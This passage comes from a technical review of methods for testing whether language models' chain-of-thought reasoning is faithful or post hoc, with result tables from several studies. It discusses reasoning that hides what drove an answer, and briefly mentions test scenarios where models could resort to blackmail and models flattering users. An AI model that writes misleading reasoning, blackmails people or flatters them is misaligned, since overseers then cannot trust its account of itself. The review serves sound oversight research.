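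The corrected score measures agreement relative to what a habit of choosing the same letter would produce, so it isn't a percentage, as the last figure shows. With four options, a model that always picks the same option wherever it appears will choose the same letter about a quarter of the time, so its score could reach 4.

After the correction, the left side of the Pythia V became much shallower. In a linear fit across all the models and tasks, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected score. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the measure captures faithfulness at all. If it did, more accurate models would automatically reason less faithfully, a conclusion the researchers rejected.

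Some of that correlation probably comes from the formula, because a model that understands the options better has a lower $L$, which raises its score even if $S(0)$ stays the same. However, Bentham and colleagues also tried a version with no division, in which the model saw the options in one order without reasoning and in another order with it. The correlation with accuracy was stronger in that version ($R^2 = 0.86$). The table shows ARC Challenge under both arrangements.

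| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Same-answer rate, same order | Same-answer rate, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 24% | 99.6% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 1B | 22% | 35.6% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 76.4% | 75.2% |

When the answer choices are in different orders, both Pythia models give the same answer with and without reasoning about as often as two random guesses would match. The difference between them in the previous column came entirely from their tendency to favor certain answer letters. The Llama 2 trend remains and becomes steeper, because agreement falls by 15 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by only one for the 70-billion-parameter model. Bentham and colleagues still preferred the corrected score, because the second arrangement changes the order and adds the reasoning at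 the same time, so either could change the answer.

### What remains of the claim about size

In the left half of the 2023 V, small models seemed to ignore their reasoning, but a habit of favoring certain answer letters is a good alternative explanation. Bentham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can check whether its small models had this habit. The addition results fit this explanation, because models had to write out a number instead of choosing a letter, and agreement rose with size without forming a V.

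The right half of the curve, where agreement rises with ability, is better supported, but it justifies a more modest claim. Because of the limit given in the previous section, agreement must be high when a model is accurate both with and without reasoning. Size matters here because larger models tend to be more accurate. The turning point should therefore vary with the model family and the task, and it does, so the figure of 13 billion parameters has no general meaning. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size in the newer models they tested.

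Rising agreement also doesn't show that a larger model's reasoning is less faithful, since reasoning can be post hoc and still faithful, as in the whale example. Bentham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if a capable model has stored in its parameters the same information that it would otherwise write out. The next section covers how to distinguish such cases from unfaithful reasoning.

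### Larger models on a task that needs written steps

If agreement rises only because larger models can answer more questions directly, it should stay low on questions that even the larger models can't answer directly. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each problem starts with the letters A to D in four boxes and lists 2 to 24 swaps. The model writes out the full arrangement after every swap, then gives the final arrangement as its answer.

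A program can work out every arrangement, so Xin could replace one line of the model's text with a wrong arrangement, let the model continue, and know what should follow. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, giving B, A, C, D. Xin changes that line to D, A, C, B. If the next swap exchanges boxes 2 and 3, a model that relies on the text will write D, C, A, B, and one that reworks the problem from the question will write B, C, A, D. Xin measured a model's reliance on the text as the share of problems on which it follows the changed line through to its answer.

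These are the results for the Qwen3 models that Alibaba had trained further as assistants, with their thinking mode switched off.

| Model | Accuracy without steps, 2 swaps | Accuracy without steps, 4 or more swaps | Follows the changed line | Follows it, where its own steps were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9% | 4% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 5% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 5% | 91% | 91% |
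| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 5% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

Four letters can be arranged in 24 ways, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. Without written steps, none of the capable models in the study did better than that on problems with four or more swaps. Qwen3-14B solved nearly all the problems when it wrote the steps, so its no-reasoning answer would match its final answer on about 58% of the two-swap problems and about 4% of the longer ones. The two-swap results resemble the 2023 pattern, in which larger models depend less on their written reasoning. On the longer problems, larger models need the written reasoning and follow it more closely.

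Across the 25 models, Xin found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's reliance on the text and its accuracy on the steps. Some of this is inevitable, because a model that can't carry out a swap can't follow a changed line either. Xin therefore looked separately at the problems where the model's own steps were right. Among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well, reliance still rose with size (a rank correlation of 0.80). This evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.002 suggests, since eight of the 12 are versions of Qwen3, in pairs of the same size.

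Lanham and colleagues studied only models that had gone through RLHF. They thought models without it might depend more on their own text, because those models have learned only to continue text plausibly. Xin also compared each Qwen3 model with its base version from before that further training. From 4 billion parameters upwards, reliance differed by less than 0.03. At 1.7 billion, the base model relied on its text much less (58% against 86%), but it was also much worse at the task.

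These results come from one artificial task that requires exact step-by-step tracking. A model that follows a changed line may also still be doing some parallel calculation internally. But the results help explain why measurements of the effect of model size can disagree, depending on whether the models can answer the questions without written reasoning.

### What current models can answer without writing

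What models can answer without written reasoning has to be measured again for each generation. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-OSS 120B, on five sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA-Diamond, the similar but broader SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and two sets of medical questions, MedQA and MedXpertQA. On average, the models got 53.4% right when forced to answer without any reasoning and 76.9% after their full reasoning.

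Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two answers matched, but the accuracies limit the possible range. At least 23.5% of the answers must have changed, so the same-answer rate at the 0% point is at most 76.5%. By the limit in the previous section, it is at least 30.3%. The reasoning could therefore matter a lot on questions of this difficulty, but the range is too wide to say how much.

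With a budget of 500 reasoning tokens, accuracy was 65.5%, about halfway from the no-reasoning figure to the full-reasoning one. A budget of 4,000 tokens raised it to 75.0%. However, these figures don't form an early-answering curve, because a model that finished within the budget kept its own answer, and every model finished some questions in a few hundred tokens.

The no-reasoning accuracy of a reasoning model may also understate what a model can do in one step. Wang and colleagues gave the same questions to Jev, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, which chooses from a list of options without writing any text. With only the question and the options, Jev got 68.0% right, more than the reasoning models did with 500 tokens of thinking.

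| Question set | Jev, question only | Seven reasoning models, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 32.2% | 48.9% |

Jev's score shows that a hard-looking exam question doesn't necessarily require written steps, though Jev may have seen some of these public questions in training. Because Jev is a different model, its score doesn't show that the seven reasoning models know the answers in advance. If a single model had both of the accuracies shown for MMLU-Pro, it would have to give the same answer with and without reasoning at least 71% of the time. The same calculation gives no minimum for MedXpertQA.

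*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) sorts 738 questions from real tasks by how many thinking tokens a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model needs to answer them. Open models that answer in one step perform close to their best on the questions that need no thinking, and make most of their errors on the rest. On the questions that need thinking, those with 27 billion parameters got 62% to 70% right, and those with 4 or 9 billion got 53% to 60%. Size therefore helps, but much less than thinking does.

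Training a model to reason doesn't seem to improve what it can do in one step either. The same study built a one-step model, Kev, from two versions of Qwen3.5, one of which had already learned to think before answering. At 9 billion parameters, both versions got 90.1% on the real-task questions. At 4 billion, they got 87.2% and 87.4%. If this holds more widely, accuracy with no written reasoning (the 0% point) will rise as models gain knowledge and get better at quick judgements, but longer calculations will still need written steps.

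How much a model knows about the events in a question also depends on how recent they are. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the no-reasoning forecast matched the model's usual forecast on 64% of questions from late 2025 but only 56% of questions from the first quarter of 2026. This may be because the model had learned less about the later events and so had a weaker first guess. When the answer position was held fixed, reasoning mostly increased the probability of the candidate already ahead and raised accuracy only a little.

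An experimenter comparing two models should report each model's accuracy without reasoning next to its same-answer rate, and reorder the answer options to check whether either model favours certain letters. Ideally, the test should also include questions of graded difficulty, such as sums or swaps, to find the point where each model's direct answers fall to chance. A larger model may have the same curve as a smaller one, only shifted towards harder questions, and an experimenter who tested just one level of difficulty would mistake that shift for a difference in faithfulness.

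## Deciding whether the reasoning was post hoc

An early-answering curve shows how often a model gives the same answer when part of its reasoning is removed. Calling the removed part post hoc requires a further inference. Lanham and colleagues argued that if further steps no longer change the answer, the model presumably wrote them after its conclusion had become inevitable. This is a reasonable first guess, but a forced answer only shows what the model would answer if stopped at the cut. The conclusion is inevitable only if the model would also reach it after any other continuation it might plausibly have written. And because the experiment removes text, it can't show whether the model used that text when it was available.

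### Three routes to an unchanged answer

Suppose the model answering the question about Huhulians and their televisions adds a fifth sentence that repeats the multiplication as a check. An experimenter could change the third sentence to give 6% instead of 7.2%, let the model write the rest again, and see which option it chooses. The table shows three ways the model might arrive at D. The answers are illustrative.

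| How the model arrives at D | Forced answers after 0 to 5 sentences | Answer if the third sentence gives 6% |
|---|---|---|
| It has the answer before writing and ignores the text | D, D, D, D, D, D | D |
| It works out the answer in the third sentence, then checks it | B, B, B, D, D, D | C, or D if it notices the error |
| It could answer directly, but also uses what it has written | D, D, D, D, D, D | C |

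Early-answering scores can't distinguish a model that ignores its written reasoning from one that uses it but would reach the same answer without it, because both give the same forced answers. Philosophers call the second case overdetermination, meaning that an outcome has two causes and either would have been enough. Early answering removes written reasoning but leaves the direct route from question to answer in place, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. To find out whether the reasoning contributes, the experimenter has to change its content.

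Checking causes a different problem, because the experimenter finds the point where the answer settled by looking back from the end of the sample. Suppose a model checks its work in 100 samples and changes its answer in eight. In those eight, the answer settles at the check or later, so the check counts as useful. In the other 92, the check comes after the answer has settled, so it looks redundant. But a developer who removed this kind of check would also lose the eight corrections. The loss can be large. When Liu and Wang stopped a model after ten identical forced answers, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 36 percentage points.

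Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as in the whale example, even if the text had no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues note this themselves, and add that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post hoc.

### What a changed answer can mean

When cutting the reasoning short changes the answer, the missing text often did make a difference, but text can determine an answer and still misrepresent where it came from. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from AQuA. Without a hint, Llama 3.1 8B answered E. When the prompt contained a hint towards the correct answer, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. Cutting that derivation short may well change the answer, since the model didn't reach B without the hint. A change would show that the answer depends on the text, but not that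 the text is faithful.

The early answer may also be a guess. A guess that differs from the final answer still shows that the model couldn't answer without writing, but it doesn't show that any particular step moved it from one view to another. To tell guesses from real intermediate answers, Scalena and colleagues collected the wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b held with high confidence partway through its reasoning on MATH-500, and compared them across independent samples for the same problem. The median overlap was 0.71, where 1 means that two samples passed through the same wrong answers and 0 means that they shared none. Random guesses at open-ended maths answers would hardly ever overlap this much, so the model was probably considering and rejecting specific candidates.

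A third possibility is that the cut itself confuses the model. Reasoning that stops partway and is followed by a request for an answer is unlike most of the text a model has learned from. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, warn that a model may change its prediction because the truncated text is unfamiliar, and not because the missing part mattered. Scalena and colleagues prefer cutting to editing because they consider edits noisy, since the result depends on how the model interprets the altered text. Both concerns are legitimate, because a cut between sentences leaves every remaining sentence as the model wrote it but ends the reasoning at a point where the model wouldn't have stopped.

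The later cuts partly control for the effect of interruption, because they also end the reasoning too soon and use the same forcing text. If nearly all the answers after 60% of the reasoning match the final one, interruption alone doesn't disrupt the model's answers. This is weaker evidence about the earliest cuts, because an empty or nearly empty block of reasoning is much more unusual than one cut off later.

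### Planting a mistake

The adding-mistakes test changes the reasoning instead of removing part of it. Lanham and colleagues took one sentence of the reasoning and prompted a language model that hadn't gone through RLHF, using examples, to write a mistaken version of up to 30 tokens. They kept the original text before that sentence, inserted the mistaken version, had the model being tested write the rest again, and forced an answer as usual. They repeated this with the mistake at different positions and computed an AOC from the share of answers that stayed the same.

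On the television question, the planted mistake was that 20% of television owners, instead of 24%, have at least four televisions. The model then wrote that 20% of 30% is 6% and chose C, 4.67%, so it had evidently used the false number.

The AOC was 0.52 on AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, 0.23 on HellaSwag, 0.21 on MMLU, 0.20 on TruthfulQA, 0.15 on OpenBookQA, 0.11 on ARC Challenge and 0.07 on ARC Easy. Each score is 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the early-answering score for the same task.

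This comparison helps separate the two cases that produce identical forced answers. ARC Easy has low scores for both early answering and adding mistakes. If the model could answer most of these easy science questions directly but also relied on its text, planted mistakes would often mislead it, and the adding-mistakes score would be high. The written reasoning therefore probably had little influence on the answer in most samples, even as a second cause.

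An unchanged answer is still ambiguous, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. A model that did this read the text closely but is scored as having ignored it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, give the example of a model that is asked for 3! and whose reasoning has been altered to read "1x2x3 = 8". If the model still answers 6, it is scored as unfaithful. They object that the test assumes the model needs its reasoning to answer correctly, and so can't show whether the model is faithful to the reasoning or to the question. To tell whether the model corrected the mistake or ignored it, the experimenter can check what the model wrote after the mistake for a restated number or a phrase that takes the mistake back.

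Multiple-choice options can also hide the effect of a planted mistake. Lanham and colleagues noticed that when faulty reasoning leads to a value that isn't among the options, the model often picks the nearest one, and they gave the television question as an example. But the faulty reasoning in that question led to 6%, which is slightly closer to 7.2% than to 4.67%. If the model had picked the nearest option, it would have returned to its original answer, D (7.2%), and the mistake would have appeared to make no difference, even though the model had followed it to 6%. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions without answer options, or by checking that a planted mistake leads to a different option.

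Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure for planting mistakes produced a plausible one at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the altered sentences may not have been mistakes. That would lower the scores somewhat, while the noise from rewriting the rest of the reasoning raises them. The 0.07 on ARC Easy is therefore better read as close to zero than as a precise measurement.

### Replacing and rewording the text

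When cutting the reasoning short changes an answer, the cause may be the lost computation rather than the lost content. In the filler-token test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether extra computation alone could account for the change. For each question, the rows ranged from no dots to the length of the longest of the 100 reasoning samples, in steps of five tokens. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any task, and accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots are unfamiliar to the model. For this model, the benefit of reasoning therefore came from something in the text.

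The result may not hold for every model. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) cites later work showing that filler tokens can serve as hidden steps of computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a different version of the test. It replaces all the reasoning with a single set of three dots, on the grounds that repeated dots give less reliable measurements, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Three dots add almost no computation, so this version no longer tests what the original did. It is close to early answering with all the reasoning removed, and an unchanged answer has the same three explanations.

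Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording of the reasoning matters. Another language model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, so that it would not steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then continued from the reworded part. On almost all tasks, accuracy closely matched that of the original reasoning, however much of the text had changed. The gains in accuracy therefore probably did not come from information hidden in the choice of words. But individual answers can change even when accuracy stays the same, as on LogiQA.

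### Altering numbers around the point where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues combined cutting with editing. In each sample, they found the sentence that raised the model's confidence in an answer the most, and called it the commitment boundary. The rise is usually abrupt. In 3,119 samples from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Depending on the question set, Gemma 4 reached it after an average of 13% to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

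They then altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025. They raised or lowered numbers at random places by a whole number from 1 to 5, forced an answer, and checked whether it matched the original. To test the text before the boundary, they removed everything after it and altered numbers in what was left. To test the text after the boundary, they kept the full reasoning and altered only the later part. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

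| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary, later text removed | Altered after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary is epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the later text isn't needed. A model with altered numbers after the boundary still has the complete original calculation, whereas a model with altered numbers before it has no other calculation to use. A fairer comparison would include a third condition, with the earlier numbers altered and the later text intact. If the model then recovered its answer from the later text, the earlier text would look unnecessary too.

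The last column also suggests that the later text influenced the answer. When half of the later numbers were altered, 28% of the answers changed, so the model evidently sometimes followed the later text even though the unaltered earlier part was enough to produce the right answer. Those samples are best described as overdetermined, meaning that the early part was sufficient but the later part also had an influence. However, the samples are a selected group, because Scalena and colleagues had already dropped those where the model was right without any reasoning.

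### Letting the model continue

The most direct test of whether a conclusion was inevitable is to let the model keep writing after the cut instead of forcing an answer. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept the first 75% of each sample's tokens, had the model write a new ending, and recorded whether it reached the same answer. They wanted to use this to judge which answers to trust when a model answers the same question many times. The table shows how often GPT-OSS 120B reached its original answer again.

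| Question set | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition maths) | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| Brumo 2025 (competition maths) | 83.8% | 56.7% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad (science problems) | 66.0% | 22.3% |

Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. The averages cover only problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so they leave out the easiest and hardest problems.

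On these problems, the first three-quarters of the reasoning often left the conclusion open. On the science problems, a wrong answer came up again less than a quarter of the time. If the model had been forced to answer at the same cut, it might still have given its original answer, because an answer can be the most likely one without being certain. The last quarter of the reasoning would then look post hoc, even though a different last quarter would usually have led to a different answer.

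A high return rate has to be compared with how often independent samples give the same answer, so the experimenter should report both. Suppose the return rate is 95%. If the model gives the same answer in 90% of new attempts, the kept text added little, but if it does so in only 30%, the kept text had nearly fixed the answer.

Forced answers and new endings are most useful when collected at the same cuts. If the forced answer matches the final one and nearly all the new endings reach it too, the model had settled on it. If the forced answer matches but the endings give different answers, the model was only leaning towards the final answer, and the rest of the reasoning mattered. If the forced answer differs but nearly all the endings reach the final one, the model hadn't yet reached its conclusion, but the text already led there. In a half-finished multiplication, for example, the remaining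 lines have a predictable result, but that alone doesn't make them post hoc.

When the model writes a new ending, it can restate the content that was removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this with a resilience score, the number of times the experimenter has to resample before a sentence's content stops reappearing later in the text. They measure a sentence's effect on the outcome only when its content is fully absent. By this measure, sentences about self-preservation had little effect in test scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail. Macar and colleagues also found that edits written by someone else had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling the model's own text, which is a reason to be cautious about planted mistakes that produce no change.

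A model forced to answer can keep reasoning after the cue to stop thinking. Han and colleagues report that when they kept only a quarter of the thinking, total token use fell to about 75% of the original 2,391 tokens per problem. If that figure is right, and they did not mean that use fell by 75%, the model wrote well over 1,000 tokens after the cue. The answers that survived the cut would then show what the model can work out again, rather than what was already fixed before the cut.

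### Reading the answer off the text

Garcia ran a form of early answering on 200 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, stopping Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asking for the answer. The model was right on 1.5% of the problems when given only the question, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% after the full reasoning. Of the problems it got right after the full reasoning, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the figure was 4.1%. The reasoning clearly wasn't a justification for an answer the models had from the start.

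Garcia then gave models finished solutions with correct steps but a wrong answer in the last line. Qwen 2.5-3B gave that wrong answer 63% of the time, although it solved 97% of the problems when the last line was right and only 6% from the question alone. When the solutions were its own reasoning, it followed a false last line 69% of the time. The model had needed each step when writing its reasoning, but it mostly copied the stated answer when reading finished reasoning.

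How often models followed the false line depended on their size and on the line's wording and position. With the plainer of two wordings, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time, Qwen 2.5-14B 6% and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. With a more emphatic wording, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it every time. Qwen3-14B, a newer model, still followed a false last line 48% of the time, so size isn't the only influence. When Garcia put the wrong answer in a header before the question instead of at the end, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

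Copying affects every test that edits a finished text. Garcia ran a test in the style of Lanham and colleagues on Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the first, middle or last third of the steps. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. Most of that drop came from corrupting the sentence that stated the answer, rather than the reasoning in the final steps. When Garcia removed only that sentence, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by just four percentage points, and the largest drop, about six points, came from corrupting the middle third.

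This doesn't directly undermine the 2023 adding-mistakes scores. Lanham and colleagues used other tasks, and their model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the last line, so it had no intact or corrupted answer to copy. Scalena and colleagues' number test is more vulnerable to this problem, because the text after the boundary often states the answer and their alterations could have changed that answer. That may explain part of the 28% of answers that changed.

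Garcia recommends three precautions for such tests:

- Measure accuracy from the question alone, and don't interpret the results unless the reasoning clearly improves on it. Otherwise a model that shrugs off corrupted steps may simply be answering from the question.
- Record where the text states its answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
- Corrupt the beginning, the middle and the end separately, since a test at a single position can't distinguish reading the answer from using the calculation.

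The second precaution needs care because the replacement sentence can change the answers. Garcia's first replacement for the answer sentence, a remark about verifying the computation, made two of the models put a minus sign in front of most of their answers. A more neutral replacement removed most of the problem.

### Testing the tests on models with known reasons

All of these checks compare one output of a model with another. None of them shows whether a test gives the right verdict, because nobody knows the model's real reasons. Zaman and Srivastava tried to get around this by giving a model reasons they had chosen. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made one version of the model believe that she is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "No", but for different reasons, so an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful for the first version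 and unfaithful for the second.

A good test of faithfulness should give the matching explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs where this happens the test's diagnosticity:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i \in Z} \mathbb{1}\left[F(\varepsilon_i^{\text{match}}) > F(\varepsilon_i^{\text{other}})\right],$$

where $Z$ is the set of explanation pairs and $F$ is the score that the test gives to an explanation. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. For early answering, $F$ measures how much the model's probability for its answer changes when the explanation is cut short. The table gives its results.

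| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Completing an analogy | 0.501 | 0.300 |
| Counting objects of one kind | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Combining several facts | 0.490 | 0.465 |

Early answering did clearly better than chance in one of the eight cases and clearly worse in three, averaging 0.46. The companion tests averaged 0.49 for filler text, 0.51 for adding mistakes and 0.55 for paraphrasing, which did significantly better than chance in five cases. No test beat chance in all eight. When Zaman and Srivastava scored early answering only by whether the answer changed, its results for Qwen fell to between 0.014 and 0.082. Most of that drop comes from ties, because both explanations usually leave the answer unchanged and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Still, the drop shows that a yes-or-no result on a single sample gives very little information.

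These results count against reporting an early-answering score as a measure of faithfulness, but not against using early answering to detect post-hoc reasoning. The edited model can answer "No" without any explanation, so both explanations are post hoc, and a test for post-hoc reasoning should not be expected to favour either. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether early answering could identify the faithful explanation, which Lanham and colleagues never claimed it could do alone.

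The set-up also puts early answering at a disadvantage. In the main experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves rather than using the model's, and many are only a sentence long, so cutting them leaves a fragment. They mostly changed what the model believed by stating the new fact in the prompt. To check whether this had worked, they tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the other one. For the analogies, this was true less than half of the time, so those results mean little. On fact checking, where the edits worked nearly every time, early answering did well with one model and poorly with the other.

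Angdembay and colleagues used people's judgements instead. FaithCoT-Bench is a collection of reasoning samples that human annotators have marked as faithful or unfaithful. It includes a score that removes one step at a time and averages the effect on the answer's probability:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\right|,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $a$ is the model's answer. A higher score means that the answer depends on more of the steps, so faithful samples ought to score higher. They scored lower. Given one faithful and one unfaithful sample, the score ranked them correctly only 34.9% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. A measure closer to early answering, the average change in the answer probabilities from one cut to the next, managed 37.4%.

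The reversal was strongest where the model's answer was right. Faithful samples there averaged a score of 0.230, and samples the annotators considered post hoc averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a model that has built an argument around a borrowed answer can't. If so, this is another case of overdetermination, and genuine understanding can lower the score. Where the answer was wrong, the score distinguished faithful from post hoc samples no better or worse than chance.

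One objection to human labels, raised by Jacovi and Goldberg, is that people reading an explanation judge how plausible it is. A language model that rated the reasoning agreed with the annotators better than any other method, ranking 78.2% of pairs correctly, but it may only have shared their sense of what sounds convincing. The reversal is harder to dismiss because Angdembay and colleagues also found it in samples where they had planted a hint and knew from the changed answer that the hint was responsible. Their step-removal results come from only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

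Parcalabescu and Frank argue more generally that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when the experimenter changes its input. They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it, since a model could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes that happen to agree. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely from test to test, which would be odd if all the tests measured the same property. They describe a measure of their own as a test of self-consistency too.

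Their argument is convincing for verdicts on faithfulness. It is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether an answer depends on the text, because the experimenter controls the text and can see the answer change. Faithfulness may not even require the kind of consistency these tests measure, since a model that corrects a planted mistake fails the adding-mistakes test without having misreported anything.

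### From the observed pattern to a conclusion

The table lists the patterns an experimenter is likely to see and the strongest conclusion that each one supports.

| Observed pattern | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The answer is the same at every cut, and planted mistakes neither change it nor prompt a correction | The text probably had no effect on the answer, so the reasoning was post hoc. It may still describe the model's reasons correctly. |
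| The answer is the same at every cut, but planted mistakes change it more often than rewriting alone does | The model could answer without the text but used it when it was there. The reasoning wasn't simply post hoc. |
| The answer is the same at every cut, and the model corrects planted mistakes | The model reads its text critically. The test can't show whether it needed the text. |
| The answer changes once and then stays, and new endings from that point agree | The steps up to the change mattered. The later steps weren't needed in this sample, but they may be checks that matter in others. |
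| The forced answer matches the final one, but new endings lead to different answers | The model favoured its answer but hadn't settled on it. The later steps were not post hoc. |
| The answer changes only when the text states it | The model may have calculated late or merely read off the result. Repeat the test with the statement removed. |
| Early answers vary, and the model gives every option a similar probability | The model was guessing. It needed to write something, but no single step deserves the credit. |
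| Early answers differ from the final one, but so do forced answers at late cuts | The unfamiliar prompt or noise may be responsible. Change the forcing text and run the cuts again. |
| The answer depends on the text, but a hint that the text never mentions also changes it | The reasoning affected the answer and was still unfaithful. |

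## Making answers depend more on the reasoning

If a model's answers barely depend on its reasoning, a developer can try to change that by prompting the model differently, training it, or stopping it from looking back at the question when it answers. Researchers have reported higher early-answering scores with each method. Some gains came with better results on other tests. Others arose largely because the model had become worse at answering early, which doesn't make its reasoning a better account of how it works.

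### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to get more faithful reasoning by having a model split a question into simpler ones. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model asks itself when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and then chooses "Yes". They tested two versions. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it works in three stages:

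1. The model sees the original question and writes a list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers of others.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor its answer options. It then updates the list, filling in answers where later subquestions need them, and repeats the process until it has what it needs.
3. It sees the original question again, together with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses an option.

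Separate contexts matter because a model that can see the original question may shape each step to fit the answer it was already likely to give. A model that sees only "When was the band Paramore formed?" has no information about which date would support which answer. A hint in the original question can't affect the subanswer unless the model copies it into the subquestion. This protection doesn't extend to the third stage, where the model sees the original question and can still ignore the subanswers.

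The model was an RLHF assistant built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. It answered 300 questions from each of four sets: HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers and require combining several facts. The table gives averages over the four sets. Truncation sensitivity is the pooled area over the curve on a scale of 0 to 100.

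| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Decomposition in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Decomposition in one context changed the truncation score very little but tripled the effect of planted mistakes. It also made the model more likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion, which the reasoning didn't mention. An answer can therefore depend more on the written reasoning even when that reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. Only decomposition with separate contexts improved all three measures.

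Separate contexts also reduced accuracy by about four points. The model got 79.7% right with the same worked examples in the prompt but no reasoning. Ordinary chain of thought added 6.3 points to that, while separate contexts added 2.1 and had nearly twice the truncation sensitivity. On OpenBookQA, separate contexts did worse than no reasoning (85.7% against 88.0%). Some of the extra answer changes evidently led away from the right answer.

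The format may also explain part of the higher score. The model often went through the answer options one by one, so a cut could leave it with evidence about only some of them. It might then choose an option that the remaining text discussed. In a related result, on questions where users described their own views, separate contexts produced fewer answers that flattered the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought this was probably just because the model had failed to pass those views on to its subquestions.

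### Imitating high-scoring reasoning

Ley and colleagues tried to improve the probability-based score directly. They scored reasoning that a model had already written, then used it as examples in the prompt, as data for fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts), or to edit the model's activations. They tried this on AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA with Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, though they couldn't fine-tune GPT-4.

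For the first two methods, the researchers compared examples chosen at random with the highest-scoring ones. In some versions, they drew ten samples of reasoning for each question and kept the one with the highest score. In others, they kept only samples with a correct answer. As a baseline, they also used pairs of questions and correct answers with no reasoning.

The next table shows the fine-tuning results for the highest-scoring examples and for the plain answers. Each cell gives the early-answering score, then accuracy.

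| Model and task | Before | Trained on highest-scoring reasoning | Trained on answers without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, AQuA | 0.64 (60%) | 0.62 (58%) | 0.65 (60%) |
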